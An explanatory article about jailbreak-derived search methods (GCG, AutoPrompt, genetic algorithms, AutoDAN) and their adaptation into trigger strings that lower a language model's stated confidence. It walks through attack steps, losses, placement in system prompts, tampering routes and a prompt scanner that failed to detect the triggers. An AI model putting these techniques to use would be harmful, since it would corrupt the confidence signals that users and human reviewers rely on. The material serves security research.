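# Optimised trigger tokens that lower a language model's stated confidence

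## What is a confidence-lowering trigger, and in what sense is it a jailbreak?

A confidence-lowering trigger is a short string of words that makes a language model report less certainty in its answers when added to the model's prompt. An automated search finds the string by trying many candidate words and keeping those that lower the reported certainty. The string need not make sense to a person. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) built the first triggers of this kind in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They tested them on Meta's Llama-3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, both old models by December 2026.

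The search technique comes from research on jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Obadinma and Zhu therefore call their attack "jailbreak-based", although it lowers the model's stated confidence rather than getting it to produce refused content.

### A letter and a percentage

Suppose a language model is asked whether insulin is made by (A) the liver, (B) the pancreas, (C) the spleen or (D) the kidney. The model processes the question as a series of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and generates its reply one token at a time. The question comes after a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Here the developer asks for a letter and a percentage, and explains that 80% means a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The model replies "B, 80%".

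That 80% is the model's verbal confidence, the degree of certainty it states in its output. The model generates the "80" as text, just as it generates the "B", and the figure need not match any quantity inside the model.

Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token just before it writes the answer letter. Suppose it gives B 60%, A 12%, C 5% and D 3%, with the other 20% spread over tokens that are not answer letters. Rescaling the four letters' probabilities to sum to 100% gives B 60/80, or 75%, a little below the 80% the model stated. Obadinma and Zhu computed the measure for Llama-3-8B in much this way, which they could do because they ran the model on their own machines. Customers of many commercial models cannot see these probabilities, which is one reason verbal confidence has found practical uses. Obadinma and Zhu cite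 a system for cloud-computing outages in which on-call engineers use a model's stated confidence to decide whether to accept its diagnosis.

Either number is useful only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of answers that are correct. If a model gives 80% confidence for each of a hundred answers and eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If ninety-five are right, it is underconfident by 15 points, and if sixty are right, it is overconfident by 20. A common summary, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For example, if a model gets seventy of a hundred answers right at 90% confidence and sixty of a hundred right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 20 and 0 points and the expected calibration error is 10 points.

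A trigger could therefore improve an overconfident model's measured calibration by lowering every stated confidence score. This would still do damage, because the scores would then depend partly on a string unrelated to the question.

### Four ways to ask for the number

The prompt and sampling procedure a researcher uses affects the answer and verbal confidence a model gives. This combination of prompt and sampling procedure is called an elicitation method, and Obadinma and Zhu used four.

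With the Base prompt, the model gives only the letter and the percentage. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it writes out its reasoning first. With the multi-step prompt, it breaks its reasoning into steps, gives a confidence for each, and then gives an answer with an overall confidence. The recorded score is the geometric mean of all these confidences, so steps at 90% and 70% with a final 85% give about 81%. The multi-step prompt produces much lower scores. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama-3-8B averaged 61% with the multi-step prompt and 87% with Base, before any attack.

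Self-consistency runs the chain-of-thought prompt three times, takes the most common letter as the answer and averages the three confidence percentages. Obadinma and Zhu set the temperature, which controls how much the wording varies between runs, to 0.7 for this method and to zero for the others. The average includes any run that chose a different answer. In their example, two runs answer B at 80% and 90% and a third answers A at 95%, so the result is B at 88%.

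In all four methods, a program then extracts the letter and the number from the reply by pattern matching. If it finds no number, it records the confidence of a blind guess, which is 25% for a question with four options. Obadinma and Zhu describe such cases as rare, but under this rule a string that only garbled the format of a reply would be recorded as causing a steep loss of confidence.

### What the attack takes from jailbreaking

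In 2023 researchers published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for jailbreak suffixes, which are strings that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. GCG is a white-box attack, meaning it needs the model's weights and gradients. Other researchers soon found jailbreak strings with black-box searches, which use only the text the model writes.

Obadinma and Zhu adapted one of these black-box methods, a genetic search, to lower a model's stated confidence. Their version, ConfidenceTriggers, scores each 20-word candidate by how much it reduces the average stated confidence over a sample of questions. They class it as jailbreak-based to distinguish it from the other attacks in their study, which misspell, swap or delete words in an existing text. Those edits must be worked out separately for each text, whereas an attacker can reuse a single trigger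 string with any number of questions.

A jailbreak succeeds when a model does something it would otherwise decline to do. A confidence trigger involves no refusal, because the question is harmless and the model would have answered it anyway. The trigger lowers the stated confidence, so that "B, 80%" becomes, say, "B, 65%". Sometimes the answer changes as well, which is called an answer flip and may well be the worse result in a medical setting. Safeguards that look for dangerous requests or replies have little to detect here. When Obadinma and Zhu tried a scanner for malicious prompts from the LLM-Guard toolkit, it identified none of the prompts that contained their triggers.

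So "jailbreak" describes how the string is made. Its delivery is closer to prompt injection, in which an outsider inserts text into material that a model treats as trustworthy. The position also differs from that of the usual jailbreak suffix, since ConfidenceTriggers strings go at the end of the system prompt, before the user's question.

These triggers also differ from backdoors. To plant a backdoor, an attacker tampers with a model's training so that a phrase chosen in advance sets off hidden behaviour. Researchers have built backdoors that distort token-probability confidence. A trigger found by search leaves the weights unchanged and exploits a sensitivity the model already had. Deleting the string therefore ends a trigger attack, whereas a backdoored model stays compromised until someone retrains or replaces it.

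It is harder to distinguish a trigger from an ordinary instruction. An instruction works through its meaning. When Obadinma and Zhu added a simple request for a low confidence score to the user's question, average confidence under Base fell by 61 points on Llama-3-8B and by 63 on GPT-3.5-turbo, about twice the largest average drop from any optimised trigger. The search for a trigger selects a string for its measured effect, whatever the string means. But the search behind ConfidenceTriggers starts from a list of about 2,000 words related to uncertainty, so meaning may account for some of the effect. A second version, ConfidenceTriggers-AutoDAN, starts with sentences that GPT-4 wrote to encourage low confidence indirectly. It produces fluent English about caution and doubt, which is an optimised string but also, on any natural reading, an instruction.

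### Who would plant one, and where

Users who want a low stated confidence do not need a trigger if a polite request works, and they would be fooling only themselves. The relevant attacker is a third party who changes text that the user never sees or never checks.

Obadinma and Zhu describe three places where someone could tamper with a model's input. An intruder, or a supplier of customised chatbots, could alter the system prompt, which would then accompany every later question from an honest user. Someone could doctor a stored example (a worked question-and-answer pair that developers put in a prompt to show the expected format) and leave it in a collection from which a developer later copies it in good faith. Or someone with access to a database could change its records, so that whoever later runs them through a model gets skewed scores. In their experiments, Obadinma and Zhu placed optimised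 triggers only in the system prompt, and attacked questions and stored examples with word-level edits.

An attacker who can write to the system prompt could also put the plain request there. When Obadinma and Zhu tested this under Base, it cut confidence by 50 points on Llama-3-8B and 29 on GPT-3.5-turbo. An optimised string is worth the trouble only if it is less likely to be noticed. The original ConfidenceTriggers strings are easy to notice because they are runs of unrelated words. A filter for improbable text, tested on Llama-3-8B, caught between 86% and 100% of the prompts on which they had lowered confidence. The fluent version is more likely to go unnoticed, since a developer could mistake it for a well-meant paragraph about careful answering. Triggers are therefore a practical threat only if the attacker uses the fluent version or nobody reads the system prompt.

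### What a 15-point drop does to a review queue

The harm is easiest to see where software acts on the model's stated confidence. In a hypothetical example, a service answers 1,000 questions a day and sends every answer with a stated confidence below 80% to a human reviewer. The trigger lowers the stated confidence of every answer by exactly 15 percentage points.

| Confidence before | Answers per day | Confidence after | Sent to a reviewer? |
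|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 80% | No |
| 90% | 400 | 75% | Yes, newly |
| 85% | 200 | 70% | Yes, newly |
| 70% | 100 | 55% | Yes, as before |

The queue grows from 100 answers to 700. At six minutes each, reviewing them takes 70 hours instead of 10, and the model had not originally marked any of the 600 added answers as doubtful.

The size of the surge depends on the original scores and on how the drop is distributed across them. The 300 answers at 95% avoid review only because a 15-point drop puts them exactly on the threshold; a 16-point drop would send the whole day's output to review. If the trigger instead took 30 points off only half the answers in each row, the average drop would still be 15, but the queue would hold 550. An operator could respond to a uniform drop by lowering the threshold to 65%, which restores the original queue of 100, but once someone removes the trigger,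 the answers at 70% would go out unchecked. After an uneven drop, no single threshold would select the same answers for review as before, because some sound answers now score below doubtful ones.

Some systems instead give closer attention to answers with high confidence. Obadinma and Zhu imagine a lawyer whose model flags earlier cases when its confidence that they are relevant exceeds a threshold. An adversary who tampers with the case database could push the model's confidence in relevant cases below that threshold. The lawyer would never open those files, and nobody's workload would rise. This design seems more worrying than one that sends low-confidence answers for review, where people could at least notice a flooded queue.

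### What misplaced low confidence does to people

The evidence on people who read the confidence number directly comes from experiments on miscalibrated AI advice, none of which used an attacked model. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people saw a simulated question-answering system's confidence and bet up to ten cents on whether it was right, over 60 questions. After ten normal questions, one group saw five correct answers with confidence between 10% and 40%. The display then returned to normal, but this group went on to earn 4.2 cents per question, against 5.2 for people who had seen no such answers. People who saw five confidently wrong answers instead earned slightly less, 4.0 cents, and reduced their bets considerably more. The study varied the number of bad examples only for confidently wrong answers, so it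 is unknown how few underconfident answers would lower earnings. Confidence of 10% to 40% on a right answer is also a much more obvious error than a 15-point drop.

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a milder case. Participants guessed which city a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group. When its stated confidence averaged 60%, people adopted its advice 40% of the time, compared with 57% when it stated 70%. The advice raised their accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 11.9 in the 70% group. Only 12 of the 42 people in the underconfident group noticed that the numbers were too low.

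*Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that participants learned to compensate for an AI's underconfidence, and even for a reversed confidence scale, when they predicted from its confidence alone whether it was right and immediately found out. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave people similar feedback and told them that the AI was underconfident. Most then recognised the bias, but they trusted the AI's predictions less and still left good advice unused. Perhaps people find it easier to judge whether an AI is right than to give up their own answer for the AI's.

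Feedback of that kind is often missing outside the laboratory. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted to the quality of an AI's advice only when someone told them the correct answers. The experiments varied the advice rather than a confidence score, but they suggest that a lowered score could go uncorrected for a long time.

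Lowering a model's stated confidence may also lower users' confidence in their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that users' confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, both downwards and upwards. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty for a whole answer, as in "B, 80%", lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, while marking it on individual tokens did not.

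## How do gradients find tokens that steer a model?

Nobody can find a trigger by trying every possible string. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible strings of 20 tokens. Improving an existing string one token at a time is also slow. Each of the 20 positions has 49,999 alternatives, which makes almost a million possible swaps, and testing each one takes a forward pass, in which the model processes the whole text once.

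White-box searches such as GCG use gradients to guess which of the million possible token swaps are worth testing. They have to test swaps because tokens are discrete, and no token lies one per cent of the way from "river" to "copper". Attacking an image classifier is easier because the attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter or darker and keep going in whichever direction helps.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

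A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The rest of the calculation is arithmetic on those numbers, so changing them slightly changes the output slightly, even if no real token has the resulting embedding. The searcher chooses a loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to the desired one. The gradient is how fast the loss changes as each number in an embedding changes. One backward pass, which works through the model's calculation in reverse, gives the gradient at every position in the string.

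For a small change in an embedding, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each number's change multiplied by the matching entry of the gradient. Swapping a token replaces the current embedding with a new one, so the estimate is:

predicted change in loss = (new embedding − current embedding) · gradient

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This takes far less computation than a forward pass, so a search can rank the whole vocabulary at every position.

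In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used this estimate to attack a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. They wrote it in terms of one-hot vectors, in which the entry for the current character is 1 and all others are 0. Replacing character a with character b then changes the loss by about the gradient's entry for b minus its entry for a. This is equivalent to writing the estimate in terms of embeddings, because a model looks up an embedding by multiplying the one-hot vector by its table of embeddings.

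Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted the classifier to fail, so they chose swaps that raised its loss on the correct topic. They could alter at most 10% of a story's characters. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier's probability for the wrong topic reached a set threshold. Even with a threshold of 90%, they succeeded on more than 90% of stories.

Suppose, for example, that embeddings have two numbers instead of thousands. The string contains the word "table", whose embedding is (0, 0), and the gradient at that position is (1, −2). The loss then rises by about 1 for each unit added to the first number and falls by about 2 for each unit added to the second.

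| Candidate | Embedding | Calculation | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | (1, 1) | 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) | −1 |
| "copper" | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−2) | 1.5 |
| "maple" | (−1, 0.5) | (−1) × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) | −2 |

A search for a lower loss would rank "maple" first and "river" second, and would discard "copper".

### Where the estimate goes wrong

The gradient describes the loss only very close to the current embedding, and swapping a token moves the embedding farther than that. Suppose the true loss in the toy case is 5 + x − 2y + (x − y)², where x and y are the two numbers in the embedding. At (0, 0) the squared term and its slope are both zero, so the gradient is still (1, −2) and the predictions are the same. But the true changes in loss are +0.25 for "maple", −1 for "river" and +2.5 for "copper". "Maple", which ranked first, raises the loss slightly, and only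 "river" lowers it. A search could find this out only by running the model on the candidates.

The estimate also assumes the rest of the string stays the same. Two swaps that each lower the loss alone may raise it when made together, so these searches recalculate the gradient as the string changes.

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that distance matters in real models. It describes a search for glitch tokens, which a model handles so badly that it often cannot repeat them. The search uses the same estimate but considers only the 32 tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the current one. It found markedly fewer glitch tokens without that limit, and generally fewer when the neighbourhood was widened. This evidence is indirect because the paper reports the number of tokens found but not the size of the errors in the estimate.

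These searches therefore use the gradient to shortlist tokens and a forward pass to choose among them. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding text that activates particular features inside a model, describes the underlying assumption that a token's gradient value predicts how swapping it in will change the loss. The search can still work when this prediction is poor for individual tokens, as long as the shortlist contains some swaps that help.

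### One string for many inputs

Ebrahimi and colleagues worked out new edits for each news story. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for one short string that would produce a chosen output when added to any text. They called such strings universal adversarial triggers.

To find a trigger, the researchers added the same string to a batch of inputs and averaged the gradients. They used the average to shortlist replacement tokens for each position. They then went through the positions from left to right, keeping the few versions of the string with the lowest true loss on the batch. They also tried moving each embedding a small step along the gradient and then picking the nearest real token, but this took longer to find a good string.

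In one test, Wallace and colleagues put a three-word trigger in front of film reviews, and a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. They barred the search from using words that express an opinion, since it might otherwise have just picked negative ones. By contrast, Obadinma and Zhu started their search from words related to uncertainty.

Some triggers exploited shortcuts that a model had learned from its training data. One task was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, adding a single word to it cut one model's accuracy from 89% to below 2%. The attack aimed to make the model predict a particular wrong label, and the effective words were unusually common in training sentences with that label. The search found these words using only the model's gradients, without any data on how often they appeared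 with each label.

A similar search can also make a model perform better. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used one in *AutoPrompt* to find out what a model had already learned. In models that fill in a missing word, they searched for trigger tokens that made the correct word or label more probable. At each step they chose one position in the trigger, used the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, and ran the model with each one. They tested these candidates on different examples from those used to make the shortlist, and picked the final string using another set, which reduces the risk of choosing a string that works on only a few examples.

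On film reviews, the model RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with an optimised prompt and 85.2% with one the researchers wrote by hand. BERT, an older model, reached 82.3% and 63.2% respectively. The best prompt for RoBERTa contained a run of unrelated words. Strings that look like nonsense can evidently affect a model reliably, and the effect need not be harmful.

### From AutoPrompt to GCG

By 2023 researchers had tried automatic search against chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, and some had reported that it did not produce reliable attacks. Zou, Wang and colleagues succeeded with GCG, which they describe as a simple extension of AutoPrompt (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023).

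Zou and colleagues first had to express "the model complies" as a loss. A loss based on one complete answer would favour that wording over every other way of complying, so they chose a target sentence for only the start of the reply, in which the model agrees and restates the request. For a harmless request, it might be "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup". They expected that a model that began this way would usually go on to answer. A one-word target such as "Sure" would be too easy to meet, because a string could raise that word's probability by changing the subject.

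The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes the target sentence. That probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated as if the model had already written the ones before it. If a three-token target has probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the product is 0.02 and the loss is 3.9. If swapping a trigger token changes them to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the product rises to 0.1 and the loss falls to 2.3. The loss falls with small improvements long before the model would write the sentence, so the search can make progress while the model is still refusing.

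Each step of GCG begins with a backward pass, which gives a gradient value for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix. GCG shortlists the tokens with the most promising values at each position. It then draws a random sample of candidates, each of which differs from the current suffix by one shortlisted token, and calculates the true loss for each. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the suffix for the next step. In the main experiments, a full run tested 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, which is about a quarter of the number of single-token swaps available at any one step.

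AutoPrompt chooses one token position before it tests any replacements, whereas GCG compares candidates from all positions at once. Zou and colleagues found that this seemingly minor change had a large effect when they tried to make models output exact harmful strings, with both methods given the same number of tests per step. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. Two other methods, which optimise a continuous stand-in for the trigger and then convert it to tokens, never succeeded.

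### Adding up the losses

A suffix built for one request may fail on another. To build one suffix for many requests, GCG sums the gradients from several requests before shortlisting swaps, then sums the losses before choosing one. Suppose one swap changes the loss by −3 on the first request and +2 on the second, and another changes it by −1 on both. The totals are −1 and −2, so GCG chooses the second swap, even though the first works better on the first request alone.

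Zou and colleagues used GCG to build one suffix for each model from 25 harmful requests. Vicuna-7B's suffix worked on all 25 requests and Llama-2-7B's on 88% of them. Both worked nearly as often on 100 requests not used in the search. AutoPrompt did just as well on Vicuna-7B but reached only 36% on Llama-2-7B, so GCG's advantage was mainly on the model that was harder to attack.

On Llama-2-7B, a shared suffix did better than suffixes tailored to each request, which worked on only 56% of requests. The extra requests may have steered the search away from strings that lower the loss without producing a real answer, although the experiment did not test this. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for GCG strings hidden in material that an AI agent reads. On Qwen3-4B, strings built for a single task succeeded in 61.3% of tests,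 compared with 47.5% for strings built for many tasks.

### A low loss is not the same as success

GCG minimises the loss only on the first sentence of a reply, so a model can begin by agreeing and then refuse or write something useless. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and found an attack success rate of 93.3% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful.

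The rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, the largest of the three models. Tan and colleagues, who work at the AI security company Hydrox AI, conclude that larger models are harder to attack in this way. They may be right, but the three models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. Tan and colleagues also ran shorter searches than Zou and colleagues to save computing time, and a longer search might well have done better on the largest model. GCG still worked on Qwen3-4B, a newer model of moderate size.

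### Other goals for the same search

Wallace and colleagues pointed out that the loss is the only part of their search that depends on the task. *The Safety Operator* (2026) applies GCG to tokens appended to a safety instruction, with a loss calculated from pairs of harmful and harmless queries. The search keeps a new string only if the true loss improves.

Wu and colleagues' search for glitch tokens is closer to the subject of confidence because it is designed to make the model uncertain. It maximises entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when nearly all of it is on one. Glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal tokens in all the models they analysed. But entropy is closer to token-probability confidence than to verbal confidence.

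In principle, GCG could target verbal confidence directly. The target sentence for the insulin question would be "B, 65%" instead of an agreement to help. The loss would then match the attacker's aim more closely than it does in a jailbreak, because the attacker wants the stated number itself. A chain-of-thought prompt would complicate this, since the string may also change the reasoning before the number.

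### Does the string have to come at the end?

GCG can optimise tokens anywhere in the prompt, although it is usually described as a search for suffixes. The backward pass gives a gradient at every position, and whoever runs the search chooses which positions it may change.

Trigger tokens may work better at the end of the user's message, because chat software inserts a few standard tokens between the message and the model's reply, and a suffix sits right next to them. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, took 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks of Google's Gemma2-2B and stopped information from passing directly from the suffix to those standard tokens. Almost all the jailbreaks then failed. Blocking the suffix's direct influence on other parts of the text only occasionally made them fail. They tested only suffixes, so the experiment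 could not show whether a string placed elsewhere would work as well.

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG twice on 100 harmful requests and five open models of about 7 billion parameters each, once with the string after the request and once with it before. Both runs used the same loss. GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. They then moved each finished string to the other end of the request and tested it again.

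| Model | Prefix, in its own position | Suffix, in its own position | Prefix, in either position | Suffix, in either position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10% | 11% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% | 61% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% | 36% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% | 99% | 97% |

Suffixes did better on four of the five models when each string stayed in its own position, and prefixes did better on Qwen2.5-7B. Suffixes averaged 56% and prefixes 52%. With only 100 requests per model, the gaps of 1 point on DeepSeek-7B and 5 points on Llama-2-7B could easily be chance. The gaps on Mistral-7B, where suffixes did better, and Qwen2.5-7B, where prefixes did better, are less likely to be chance.

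The last two columns count an attack as successful if the string worked in at least one of the two positions. Each string gets a second try, so these rates can't be lower than the rates for a single position. Eddoubi and colleagues take the increases as evidence that tests with a fixed position underestimate the risk. This is a fair warning to people who test defences, since a real attacker can also try twice. But the increases don't show that moving a string is better than running the search again and trying a second suffix, for example.

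Other experiments also suggest that triggers don't have to go at the end. Wallace and colleagues built their triggers for the front of a passage, and many still worked when moved to the end. One trigger's success rate rose from 31.6% to 37.4%. In a small pilot on Llama-2-7B, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (*SlotGCG*, 2026) found that the end was not the position with the lowest loss for any of 50 prompts.

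Prefixes may work somewhat differently from suffixes inside the model. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes. In successful suffix attacks, the later layers gave more attention to the suffix than to the request, while in successful prefix attacks, most layers gave more attention to the request than to the prefix. Ben-Tov and colleagues' account may therefore hold for suffixes but not for every optimised string.

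ConfidenceTriggers puts its strings at the end of the system prompt, before the user's question. The success of GCG prefixes suggests that a string placed before the question can strongly affect the reply, although Eddoubi and colleagues put their prefixes in the user's message and measured compliance with harmful requests.

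## How can a trigger be found from the model's text alone?

GCG cannot run directly on a model such as GPT-3.5-turbo because OpenAI does not release the weights or gradients. But anyone with access can change the prompt and check whether the confidence stated in the reply goes down. ConfidenceTriggers finds its strings by repeating that test tens of thousands of times.

The method is a genetic algorithm, a search loosely modelled on natural selection. It scores a population of candidate strings, builds new strings from parts of the better ones, makes some random changes and repeats the process. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023) had already used a genetic algorithm to find jailbreak suffixes in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, and Obadinma and Zhu kept most of their design.

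### The steps of the search

Before the search starts, the model answers 200 randomly chosen training questions without a trigger, using each of the four elicitation methods, to give a baseline average confidence for each. The program then builds 20 candidate strings, each with 20 words picked at random from the list of about 2,000 words related to uncertainty. Even with that short list, there are about 10^66 possible strings.

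Each round, or generation, then goes as follows:

1. The program adds each candidate to the end of the system prompt, and the model answers 12 random training questions with each elicitation method, or 48 in all. For each method, the program takes the average confidence with the candidate and subtracts the baseline. The candidate's score is the mean of the four results, so −9 means that confidence fell by nine points.
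2. The four candidates with the lowest scores, called elites, go into the next generation unchanged.
3. The program picks two candidates at random and makes the one with the lower score a parent. It does this again to get a second parent. This is called tournament selection.
4. It cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps the parts after the cut, which makes two new strings. This is single-point crossover.
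5. It makes a third new string by mutation, replacing 20% of the words, or four out of 20, with random ones.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the next generation has 20 strings.

After the last generation, the model answers 200 questions per elicitation method with each of the 20 surviving strings. The string that produces the lowest average stated confidence becomes the trigger.

Obadinma and Zhu describe mutation slightly differently in their main text and appendix. In the main text, each word that is not replaced comes at random from either parent. In the appendix, all of these words come from the same parent.

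Tournament selection favours good strings only mildly. If each tournament compares two different strings, the best of 20 wins 10% of tournaments, a middling one wins about 5%, and the worst wins none. Crossover only rearranges words already in the population, which starts with at most 400 different words, so any other word has to come from mutation. Each new generation has room for five mutated strings, so mutation draws 20 random words per generation, or 400 over 20 generations.

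The baseline makes the scores easier to read but doesn't affect which candidate wins, since the program subtracts the same figures from every candidate's results.

Obadinma and Zhu write that, while optimising an attack, they rejected changes that left a reply without a confidence figure unless the answer also flipped. But their pseudocode for the trigger search doesn't include this step, so a string that garbled the replies could still score well.

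### One generation with placeholder words

The following example uses five candidates of five words each, one elite, and a baseline confidence of 85%. The words are arbitrary and the scores are invented.

| Candidate | Average confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| river copper maple lantern table | 80% | −5 |
| window pepper cloud basket violin | 76% | −9 |
| garden pencil harbour cotton bridge | 84% | −1 |
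| saddle ribbon orange candle marble | 79% | −6 |
| button forest kettle mirror island | 87% | +2 |

The "window" string has the lowest score, so the program keeps it as the elite. In the first tournament, the program draws the "river" and "button" strings, and "river" wins. In the second, it draws "garden" and "saddle", and "saddle" wins.

The program cuts both parents after the second word. Crossover gives "river copper orange candle marble" and "saddle ribbon maple lantern table". To make the mutated string, the program copies the parent that starts with "river" and replaces one of its five words, which might give "river copper walnut lantern table".

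The new generation now has four strings and needs one more. Suppose the next two tournaments choose "window" and "saddle" as parents, with a cut after the third word. The first new string, "window pepper cloud candle marble", fills the last place, and the program discards the other two strings from that pair.

The new strings get their scores in the next generation. "Window pepper cloud candle marble" combines parts of the two best candidates, but it may do worse than either, because a word's effect can depend on the words around it.

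### What Obadinma and Zhu changed

Tournaments of two, single-point crossover and the survival of the top fifth of candidates all come from Lapid and colleagues. So does scoring each candidate on a fresh random sample of training examples instead of the whole set.

The main change from Lapid and colleagues' method to Obadinma and Zhu's is the score. Lapid and colleagues wanted the model to comply with harmful requests, but a reply doesn't include a measure of how close it is to complying. They therefore used a second model to embed both the reply and a target phrase of agreement, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Obadinma and Zhu didn't need this step because the model's reply includes the confidence score they wanted to lower.

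Lapid and colleagues built their strings from random tokens in the target model's vocabulary. ConfidenceTriggers instead uses ordinary words and needs no information about how the model splits text into tokens. A 20-word trigger may therefore be longer than 20 tokens.

In Lapid and colleagues' tests, the best version of their search had an average attack success rate of 95.5% on Vicuna-7B and 98.7% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.6% and 16.3% without a suffix. They counted a reply as a success if it began with the target phrase and contained none of a few stock refusals, and they had instructed the models to begin with that phrase whenever they knew the answer. These conditions are generous, so the figures are better evidence of how well the search produced the target phrase than of how harmful the replies were.

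### How reliable is a score from 48 answers?

Each candidate's score depends partly on luck, because candidates get different random questions. A candidate can look effective because the model would have been less confident on its questions anyway.

Suppose stated confidence varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points within each elicitation method, a figure assumed here and not taken from Obadinma and Zhu. The standard error, or typical error in an average, is then 20/√48, or about 2.9 points, and for the difference between two candidates it is about 4.1 points. A string that really lowers confidence by three points more than another will still get the worse score nearly a quarter of the time.

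The best score in a generation is also likely to overstate how effective that candidate is. If all 20 candidates were equally effective, the one with the highest score would on average appear more than five points better than it was. The search limits this by scoring the elites again on new questions in the next generation, so a string that survived by luck will often drop out.

The final round is much more precise. With 800 answers per string, the standard error in the same example is about 0.7 points, so a three-point difference would almost always show up. But this round only compares the remaining strings, and the search may already have discarded a better one because of an unlucky score.

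Even the final winner's score slightly overstates its effect, which is one reason to test a trigger on other questions. For MedMCQA, which has medical questions, and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, Obadinma and Zhu used 70% of the questions for the search and drew 200 test questions from the rest. For TruthfulQA, they searched on 197 questions with five options, fewer than the 200 that the first and last rounds call for, and tested on 203 questions with four options.

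### The cost in model calls

Obadinma and Zhu give an approximate formula for the number of calls. With their settings, and with G as the number of generations, it is:

(4 × 200) + (G × 12 × 4 × 20) + (20 × 4 × 200) = 800 + 960G + 16,000

The first term counts the calls for the baseline, the second those for the search and the third those for the final round. The search ran for between 20 and 50 generations, which brings the total to between 36,000 and 64,800 calls. With 20 generations, the final round accounts for 44% of the total.

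The formula counts each use of an elicitation method as one call, but self-consistency samples three replies. Since a quarter of the calls use self-consistency, the model writes 1.5 times as many replies as the formula gives, which is 54,000 for 20 generations and 97,200 for 50. Obadinma and Zhu capped each reply at 400 tokens. Many are far shorter, because a reply to the Base prompt needs only a letter and a percentage.

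Lapid and colleagues used 50,000 to 150,000 queries per search, depending on the size of the population.

### Evolving sentences instead of word lists

ConfidenceTriggers-AutoDAN, the fluent version, uses the same cycle of scoring, selection, crossover and mutation but works on natural sentences. Its methods come from *AutoDAN* (2023), which describes a genetic search for readable jailbreak prompts.

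The original AutoDAN starts from an existing jailbreak prompt and has a language model write variations on it. No comparable collection of prompts existed for lowering confidence, so Obadinma and Zhu started from 20 sentences written by GPT-4.

The search then changes these sentences at two levels. At the word level, it keeps a dictionary of scores for the words in the candidates, excluding proper nouns and common words such as "the". A word's score comes from the scores of the sentences that contain it. When the word appears again in a later generation, its new score is the average of the old score and the latest one, so 6 and 10 give 8. Averaging keeps one lucky result from counting for too much. The program looks up synonyms for each word in a sentence and sometimes swaps in one that is in the dictionary, with probabilities that depend on the scores.

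At the sentence level, GPT-4 does the crossover and mutation. For about half the pairs, it merges the two parents into one short text that gives priority to the first parent, then does so again with the order reversed. This avoids the bad grammar that would usually result from cutting two sentences in the middle and joining the halves. Mutation always takes place, and GPT-4 does it by rewording a sentence without changing its length. The program chooses parents by a weighted random draw instead of a tournament, with better odds for sentences that lowered confidence more.

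This version ran for 100 generations with otherwise similar settings. If the same formula applies, it made 112,800 calls to the target model, plus the calls to GPT-4. The attacker needs a second model that writes well, but still doesn't need the target's weights.

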